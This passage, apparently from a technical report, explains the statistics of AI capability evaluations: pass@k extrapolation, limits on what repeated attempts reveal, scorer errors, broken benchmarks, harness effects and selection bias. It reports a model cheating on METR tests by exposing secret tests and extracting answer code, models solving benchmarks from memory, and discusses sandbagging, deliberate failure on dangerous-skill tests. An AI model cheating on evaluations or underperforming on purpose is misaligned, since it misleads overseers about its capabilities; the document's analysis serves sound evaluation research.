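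A quantity that changes in proportion to a fixed power of k follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the form of the power law depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. If the density of tasks near zero is about C × p^(b − 1), then for large k:

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the average failure rate. Halving that rate takes twice as many attempts if b is 1 and four times as many if b is 0.5. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law for large k implies this pattern of hard tasks.

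The theory explains an exception in earlier work on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. For most of the models tested on 159 harmful requests, the average success rate followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that attackers had succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the average down.

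They also propose estimating b by fitting a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities instead of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. On synthetic data with a known b, this method's error was about ten times smaller. On real data, the two methods mostly agreed, but the comparison used all the available attempts, so it didn't test forecasts from a small sample.

A few hard tasks can make a forecast failure rate far too low because they barely affect the early results. Suppose a benchmark's average failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.2, where the second term comes from its hardest tasks. The rate is 55% after one attempt and 6% after 16. A power law through those two points predicts 0.2% after 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 1.3%, about six times higher. Kazdan and colleagues raise the general problem as one of four objections to fitting curves. Another is that ordinary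 regression treats the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on as independent, although they come from the same attempts.

### Fitting the difficulty of the tasks

Kazdan and colleagues work from the table of attempts and successes. They assume, as Bowyer and colleagues do in their hierarchical model, that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, and the same formula then gives pass@k for any k. They use only the pair of parameters that makes the observed counts most likely, whereas Bowyer and colleagues average over many plausible pairs. Statisticians call the model beta-binomial because it combines a beta distribution for the tasks' success probabilities with a binomial distribution for the counts.

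The second part of the method is to make more attempts at hard tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. This saves effort because tasks with p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 are both virtually certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, so telling them apart adds almost nothing to a forecast.

Kazdan and colleagues also derive the ideal split of attempts across tasks for an evaluator who already knows each p and uses the plug-in estimate. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to √(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)). For k = 1,000, a task with a p of 0.0005 should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a p of 0.01. An impossible task should get none, but in practice evaluators have to attempt it to find out that it is probably impossible.

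To test the method, they used the data from Brown and colleagues on MATH and CodeContests, and similar data on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They used at most 10,000 attempts per benchmark, or about 78 per problem for 128 problems, to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000. They then compared the predictions with results from all the attempts. Their predictions were the closest overall, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of other methods, which means the typical error was less than about a third as large.

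This result is harder to interpret because Kazdan and colleagues seem to have compared their method with a weaker version of curve fitting than the formula from Brown and colleagues. The version in the comparison often predicted pass rates above 100%, which Brown and colleagues' formula can't do. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues print is a straight line between the logarithm of pass@k and the logarithm of k. With a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 60%, that line gives a pass@1000 of 169%, while Brown and colleagues' formula gives 87%.

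They also changed the statistical model and the choice of tasks, and they say the benefit of the extra sampling is hard to isolate on real data. In simulations, the extra sampling helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones. It made little difference when most tasks were hard, because the attempts were spread almost evenly anyway.

### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

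Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more tasks generally doesn't remove the need for assumptions. With n attempts per task, even an unlimited number of tasks can't determine pass@k for a k above n. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but the central argument is short enough to check.

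Consider two benchmarks. On one, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On the other, half of the tasks have a p of 0.211 and half have a p of 0.789. If a model makes three attempts at each task, both benchmarks produce the same results: a quarter of the tasks with no successes, a quarter with one, a quarter with two and a quarter with three. The average failure rates are equal up to k = 3 and then separate:

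| k | Failure rate, evenly spread | Failure rate, two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00000000002 |

A million tasks with three attempts each couldn't distinguish these benchmarks. A fourth attempt per task would begin to.

The general argument uses the moments of the distribution of success probabilities, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on over all tasks, where p is a task's success probability. The probability of c successes in n attempts is C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c), a polynomial in p of degree n. Its average over tasks therefore depends only on the first n moments. Two benchmarks that share those moments give the same distribution of success counts, however many tasks the evaluator samples from each.

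The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which includes powers of p up to p^k. The counts are enough to calculate it only if k is at most n, because for larger k it also depends on moments of p that the counts don't determine. No method that relies on the counts alone can therefore calculate it for k above n, which is a stronger result than the lack of an unbiased estimate.

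The counts still provide some information about larger k. Because p is between 0 and 1, the first n moments limit what the later ones can be. The values of pass@k that remain possible form the identified set. If success probabilities are evenly spread and each task gets 64 attempts, the failure rate at k = 1,000 could be anything from 0.00091 to 0.00111. A range this narrow may be good enough for most purposes.

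### Exceptions to the limit

Sometimes the first n moments fit only one distribution. For example, two attempts per task are enough if every task has the same p. The average of p² then equals the square of the average of p, which happens only if p doesn't vary. With unlimited tasks, the evaluator would know p exactly and could calculate pass@k for any k. Singh and Singh therefore call the limit generic, meaning that it holds except in special cases like this one.

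The case is different for a fixed benchmark, where an evaluator cares only about, say, 100 particular tasks and keeps a separate count of successes for each. Different values of a task's success probability p give different distributions of counts, so in principle the counts determine every task's p and therefore pass@k for any k. Singh and Singh accept this and restrict their theorem to tasks drawn at random from a wider class, or to counts pooled without regard to which task they came from.

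This exception helps little in practice, because learning a task's exact distribution of counts would require repeating the study many times, which means making more attempts at the task. After 16 failures in a single study, a task's pass@1000 could still be anywhere from 0 to almost 1.

Both cases also assume independent attempts with a fixed p. If evaluators give hard tasks more attempts, as Kazdan and colleagues do, n varies between tasks. The beta-binomial model can handle this, but its forecast still depends on how well a beta distribution describes the tasks' success probabilities.

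### What 16 and 64 attempts leave open

Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt data to measure how much this matters. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true p, then calculated the counts that an unlimited supply of such tasks would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. From those counts, they found the lowest and highest possible failure rates at k = 1,000:

| Model and benchmark | Failure rate, all attempts | Possible range, 16 per task | Possible range, 64 per task |
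|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the top of the 16-attempt range for the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is about 2,600 times the bottom, compared with only 1.5 times on CodeContests. In terms of pass@1000, however, the CodeContests range is wider, running from 22% to 50%, while the MATH range runs from 92% to almost 100%. If the tasks were cyberattacks, the CodeContests range would be more worrying. The ratio between failure rates matters more to someone who relies on attacks continuing to fail, such as a developer testing a model's safeguards.

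Extrapolating from n = 64 attempts to k = 1,000 should be hard when a benchmark has many tasks with p between 1/1,000 and 1/64, because these tasks will often show no successes in 64 attempts but will probably be solved within 1,000. Singh and Singh found that such tasks are a useful warning sign but don't reliably indicate how wide the range will be. On GSM8K, all the failures at k = 1,000 came from one task in that band, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Every other task had a success rate above 20%, so the counts isolated the hard task's contribution and the range was very narrow.

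They also built synthetic benchmarks with the same nine hard tasks and varied only the 119 easy ones. Varying the easy tasks didn't change the failure rate at k = 1,000, but with 16 attempts per task, it changed the relative width of the range by a factor of 28. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the range from the full set of counts, not from a simple summary of the hard tasks.

Sixty-four attempts were enough in these four cases, but four hand-picked cases don't show that 64 is usually enough. The ranges also assume an unlimited number of tasks, so they leave out the random error from testing only 128 or 140 tasks.

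### A range for a real benchmark

Singh and Singh also give a range that does allow for a limited number of tasks. Let u be the true average failure rate after n attempts. For any k of at least n:

u^(k/n) ≤ failure rate after k attempts ≤ u

The failure rate over k attempts is highest, at u, when each task is either impossible or certain to be solved, because attempts beyond the first n then achieve nothing. It is lowest when every task has the same p. In that case (1 − p)^n equals u, so the failure rate, (1 − p)^k, equals u^(k/n). The evaluator counts the tasks with no successes, calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for u, and uses the interval's lower limit in the lower bound, u^(k/n), and its upper limit in the upper bound, u.

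For Llama-3-70B on MATH with 16 attempts per task, about 25 of 128 tasks would remain unsolved. In simulations of this case, the typical 95% interval for pass@1000 ran from 72.5% to practically 100%. On CodeContests, pass@1000 could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. These intervals are wider than necessary because they use only the share of unsolved tasks. Singh and Singh outline a method that would use all the success counts, but they haven't implemented it.

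### Where the beta-binomial forecast failed

The same data provide a test of the beta-binomial model. Singh and Singh fitted it to the counts that 64 attempts per task would produce with unlimited tasks, so any error comes from the shape of the beta distribution and not from a small sample. For comparison, they estimated the failure rate from all 10,000 attempts, with a 95% credible interval based on the Jeffreys prior:

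| Model and benchmark | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68% (67% to 69%) | 72% |

All four forecasts fall outside the interval. On MATH and CodeContests, the forecasts underestimated pass@1000 by one to four percentage points. Errors of that size are tolerable for many purposes, but on dangerous tasks, underestimates would make the tested model look safer than it is.

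On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was about 200 times too low. A smooth beta distribution that fits 126 fairly easy tasks gives almost no probability to a single very hard one. The forecast of pass@1000 was off by only 0.2 points, so a reader who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the error. These results are compatible with those of Kazdan and colleagues, because a method can outperform others and still assume the wrong distribution shape for a particular benchmark.

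Even 10,000 attempts don't fully settle the comparison. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. If p is exactly zero for those problems, the failure rate at k = 1,000 is 71%. If each has the small positive p that the Jeffreys prior implies, the rate is 68%. The forecast of 72% therefore looks almost right under the first assumption but clearly too high under the second.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

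*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where people send a model many different requests, once each. A developer might test 1,000 requests before release and then receive 100,000 of the same kind. If the requests have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)….

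In most of their experiments, the researchers, mostly at Anthropic, calculated the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than recording yes-or-no results. They could do this directly because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This method can detect a p of one in a million without a million attempts. The limit Singh and Singh proved applies to counts of successes, not to probabilities calculated this way, so testing more requests does improve the forecast here.

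What they have to extrapolate is how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line:

score of the worst 1 in n requests ≈ A + B × log(n)

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 requests has a p of 10^−6 and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by another third each time the requests become ten times rarer, so the worst 1 in 10,000 would have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%.

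Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and versions of them from before safety training. They made forecasts using sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

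The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A safety test should preferably err high, but a developer still couldn't treat these forecasts as upper limits.

The method also has limits that more data wouldn't remove. It assumes the requests after release resemble those in the test, and attackers don't adapt when they fail. A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so the probability of any one wording may be much lower than the probability of an answer an attacker could use.

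### Splitting a task into milestones

Calculating the probability of one fixed output is of little use for long tasks such as cyberattacks, because a model can succeed through many different sequences of actions. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two other ways to estimate a very small p. Independent researchers and staff of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024).

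The milestone method starts the model at each step from a prepared state, as in the step-by-step tests of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, and multiplies the observed success rates together:

p ≈ (rate at step 1) × (rate at step 2) × … × (rate at the last step)

Suppose a task has two steps and the model passes each 5% of the time, so its success rate on the whole task, p, is 0.0025. In 100 attempts at the whole task, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each step, the evaluator can expect about five successes per step. Multiplying the two measured success rates then gives an estimate of p with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.5 from attempts at the whole task.

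Højmark and colleagues built ten short tasks with clear steps that involved work such as running code and solving puzzles. They ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each step. The milestone method's 97.5% interval missed the observed success rate on only one task when they counted a run as successful only if the model completed every step in order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the interval missed on seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low.

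The method's estimates were too low because the model often found the answer by another route. In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, for example, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the observed success rate was 79%. The same problem could undermine the argument of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues that failures at every step make success at the whole task very unlikely, because an attacker may be able to skip a step or do the steps in a different order.

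The errors also carry over to pass@k. On the hardest task, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, while the milestone method estimated the success rate p at 0.001. At those rates, pass@10 would be 26% and 1%, respectively. Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, but the lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the observed rate is 0.006, twice the upper limit of the milestone estimate.

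### Counting an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N, is for steps that the model never completes alone. Each time the model has to act, it generates N possible actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimate of p by 1/(i × (i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

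These factors are meant to measure how much information the expert provided, but they are often far too small. Even if every action on the list would work, the estimate falls by half at each step. One of the ten tasks asked the model to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, for eight steps in total. With one action per step, the formula can't give more than (1/2)^8, or 0.004. The method gave that estimate, but the model completed the task 96% of the time.

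Results on other tasks were similar:

| Task | Observed success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Debug a program | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Write three linked scripts | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.002 |

The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks and showed little relation to the observed rates. Højmark and colleagues averaged only three expert-guided runs per task and left out any that failed, which should have raised the estimates.

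A better formula for converting expert help into a probability wouldn't fully fix the method. If evaluators keep adding trivial steps to an easy task, the model's chance of success hardly changes, but the estimate falls until it matches that of a much harder task. The two tasks have the same score but very different success probabilities, so no formula could convert the score into the right probability for both.

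Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods for simulating rare events. One of them, weighted ensemble sampling, copies the runs that are making progress, drops some of the others, and adjusts each run's weight so that the final estimate stays unbiased. Unlike the milestone method, it can count every route to the answer, but it saves little effort unless evaluators can recognise progress before the model succeeds.

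## What errors does a confidence interval leave out?

A confidence interval for pass@k accounts for random variation in the attempts and, if the evaluator chooses, in the selection of tasks. It leaves out other errors, such as scoring mistakes, a weak setup or reporting only the best of several results. Running more attempts narrows the interval but doesn't correct these errors, so the estimate can look precise and still be wrong.

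Suppose a model can't do a task at all, but the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of its failures. After 10,000 attempts, the evaluator will record about 100 successes and compute a 95% interval for p of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, which excludes the true value of zero.

### Scorer mistakes

Let f be the share of failed attempts that the scorer wrongly accepts, and g the share of successful attempts that it wrongly rejects. The evaluator then measures:

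measured p = p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f

False successes raise pass@k and false failures lower it, but k affects them differently:

| k | No ability, 1% false successes | p = 0.1, perfect scorer | p = 0.1, scorer misses half of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability will get a pass@100 of 0.63. Missing half of the real successes hardly affects a capable model's pass@100, because the model will have several others. These results hold only if the scorer's mistakes are random. If a test rejects every correct solution to a task, that task's measured pass@k stays at zero for any k.

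Ruling out false successes by testing the scorer on known failures takes many wrong answers. If the scorer correctly rejects 300 in a row, its false-success rate f could still be as high as 1% at one-sided 95% confidence. To show that false successes alone would give a pass@100 of at most 0.05, it would have to reject about 5,800 in a row. On dangerous tasks, where successes are rare, it is usually easier for a person to read every attempt the scorer accepted. Finding false failures is more work because there are many more failures to read.

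### Broken tasks in well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs for a model to fix and uses unit tests to score the fixes. Expert engineers screened the problems in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

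Most of these flaws make the scorer reject correct work. In 49 problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features beyond those described. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

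If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining 19.1 points may have been unattainable.

The audit also found an error that makes scores too high. The bugs and their fixes are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the problem descriptions or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Solving problems from memory raises p on the benchmark but probably won't carry over to new bugs.

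OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss false successes. A problem whose tests accept wrong solutions would look easy and be left out of the audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

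Some of these tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best score had already reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests and copying could each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

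Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws even though each question has a definite answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians and run by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. A wrong reference answer makes the scorer reject correct work. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account by a digital agency, says the corrections raised all scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

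Technical failures can also count as wrong answers. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems when the group tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and the scorer generally marked such attempts as incorrect. Grok 4 scored 2%, with a standard error of 2 points. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored about 19%. That is unlikely for a model that solved one problem out of 48, but the standard error does not account for the possibility.

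### Attempts that break the rules

A model can also pass by exploiting the test. METR (2026) found this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

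The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the standard method excludes both of the other estimates. It describes the uncertainty that remains after METR decides how to score cheating, and that decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task the model attempted.

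The choice of how to score cheating attempts also affects pass@k. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task, of which 2 succeed honestly, 8 involve cheating and 10 fail. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a pass@5 of 0.45. Discarding them leaves 2 successes in 12 attempts and gives 0.68, while counting them as successes gives 0.98.

Each way of treating cheating can bias the estimate. Counting it as failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Discarding attempts that involve cheating avoids bias only if the model is equally likely to cheat whether or not an honest attempt would work. It also loses data where the model cheats most, and in Sol's case it left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate too high if the loophole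 exists only in the test. In a hacking evaluation, though, breaking the test environment may be evidence of the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

All three treatments also miss any cheating that nobody detects, which raises the score.

Other choices by METR have also changed its estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks and changed its testing infrastructure. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It said that as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure, results were becoming more sensitive to such choices.

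### The setup around the model

A confidence interval applies only to the setup that the evaluator used, and a different setup can change the score a lot. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the organisation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

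OpenAI had explained the cause five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

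Comparing results from different setups can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which the technology news site had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

Ordinary programming tasks show differences of a similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2, an open model from Mistral, on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses. At a temperature of 0.2 in both cases, the model solved 63.5% of the problems with the first harness and 34.9% with the second. The standard deviation between repeated runs was only 1.1 points with the first and 1.5 with the second, so an interval based on those runs would have been far too narrow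 to reflect the 28.6-point difference between harnesses.

Evaluators who test a dangerous capability with a weak setup nearly always underestimate it. The question is usually what a capable attacker could achieve, and an attacker can choose the best setup they can find. The evaluator's setup is one of those options, so its success probability can't be higher than the best setup's. If p is 0.02 in the evaluator's setup and 0.10 in a better one, pass@10 is 0.18 instead of 0.65. Thousands more attempts in the weaker setup would narrow the confidence interval around 0.18 but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

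A small token budget has the same effect because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. Suppose a model would succeed in 25% of attempts with no limit, but only two-fifths of those successes finish within the budget. The evaluator measures a p of 0.10, which gives a pass@10 of 0.65 instead of 0.94. Models were increasingly exceeding Epoch AI's token budget for FrontierMath, so in November 2025 it raised the budget tenfold and reran a selection of recent models.

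### Models that hold back

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could do badly so that its developer releases it with fewer restrictions.

Extra attempts help less the more consistently a model deliberately fails. Suppose it could succeed on half its attempts but deliberately fails 90% of those. The measured p is then 0.05 and pass@20 is still 0.64, so repeated attempts would probably expose the ability. If it deliberately fails every time, the measured pass@k is zero for every k. The 285 straight failures that would normally put pass@10 below 0.10 would then not show what the model could do if it tried.

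Several evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* worry that models increasingly notice tests and change their behaviour to pass them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. But a model can notice a test without underperforming on it, and Sol seems to have cheated to get higher scores. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for some long-term goal. He was talking about models that break rules to complete a task, so this is only indirect evidence about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

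### What the task stands for

A correctly scored test may still measure a different skill from the one that matters. Batalis (2026) gives an example from biology in *What Did We Actually Measure?* A model that can spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why their own experiment failed. The two skills overlap, but a score on the first is only indirect evidence of the second.

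Whether this error overstates or understates capability depends on the task. Multiple-choice questions tend to overstate knowledge because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Batalis illustrates this by asking for the capital of Laos, first with no options and then with four. A simulated network without defenders probably overstates success against a real company. A test that forbids internet access could understate what a model would do for a user who allows that access.

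### Attempts that fail together

The variance formulas from Milletarì and Kundu assume that attempts at a task are independent once p is fixed. Attempts that run at the same time on the same servers may not be independent, because many can fail together if a connection drops or an overloaded server cuts the model off.

Suppose busy servers reduce a model's success probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and the servers are busy for half of all batches. The average p is 0.3. An evaluator who runs 20 attempts in one batch will probably get a result near 0.1 or 0.5. The correlation between two attempts in the same batch, written ρ, is the variance between batches divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

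effective n = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.19) = 4.3

Because attempts in the same batch are correlated, the 20 attempts give about as much information as four independent ones. The standard error is 0.22, instead of the 0.10 expected from 20 independent attempts, and a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the average p of 0.3 only about 60% of the time. Running more attempts in the same batch hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about five, where ρ is the correlation between attempts in a batch. Spreading the 20 attempts over five separate batches would reduce the standard error to 0.13.

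The evaluator can't detect this problem from one batch, because the attempts within it look independent. Dependence also changes pass@k. Five attempts have a 0.83 chance of at least one success if each is in a separate batch, but only 0.69 if all five are in the same batch.

### The same test, run again

Many published scores for AI agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary from run to run. They tested three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which made 12 combinations. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 problems. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

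The highest and lowest scores from ten runs differ by about three standard deviations on average, so a wide range is expected. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, roughly what luck in the attempts would produce on 500 tasks, so a properly calculated interval would include this variation. But people often compare single-run scores without any interval, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a claimed improvement of two or three points may be only noise. They calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement, or 18,000 attempts per agent on this benchmark.

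Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests and divide the work. A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, and everything after it can then change too. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one searched a particular file and didn't fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and did.

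The earlier rule that pass@100 equals pass@1 at temperature zero therefore does not hold for real agents. At temperature zero with the weaker harness, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 35.4% and a pass@5 of about 60%, a difference of 24.9 points.

### Picking the best result

Reporting the best of several prompts inflates a score just as reporting the best of several temperatures does. Suppose a developer tries five prompts on 20 tasks, with one attempt per task, and each prompt gives a 30% chance of success on every task. On average, the best of the five scores will be about 42%. But the prompts are equally good, so a fresh test of the winner would average 30%.

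An ordinary confidence interval around the best score doesn't account for that score having been selected from five prompts. Its lower limit will be above the true rate of 30% in about 8% of such studies, compared with 2% when the prompt is chosen in advance.

Repeated runs also make it tempting to report only the best result. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one harness, but its best run reached 26.4%. Someone who ran the test ten times and published only the best could claim a 2.5-point improvement without changing anything.

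Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 are each the best of six reasoning settings. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, which is probably too wide a range to be due to chance. With OpenAI's memory features, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and "high" beat "max". Some of that small difference may be luck, so a repeat at "high" could easily score slightly below 99.9%.

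Evaluators of dangerous capabilities still have good reason to try many setups, because testing with a single weak one can badly underestimate what the model can do. As with temperature, they can remove the selection bias by testing the chosen setup on new attempts. If they don't, they should at least report how many setups they tried.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators can introduce a similar bias by deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose a model's p is 0.3 and an evaluator runs ten attempts. If at least four succeed, the evaluator stops and reports the success rate; otherwise, they run ten more and report the rate for all 20. The reported rate averages 33%, because only low early results are averaged with further attempts.

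An evaluator who hopes for a low number can do the reverse, stopping after ten attempts if two or fewer succeed and otherwise running ten more. The reported rate then averages 27%. A developer has a reason to stop after a low early result if they want the model to look safe, or to keep going if they want to advertise its skill.

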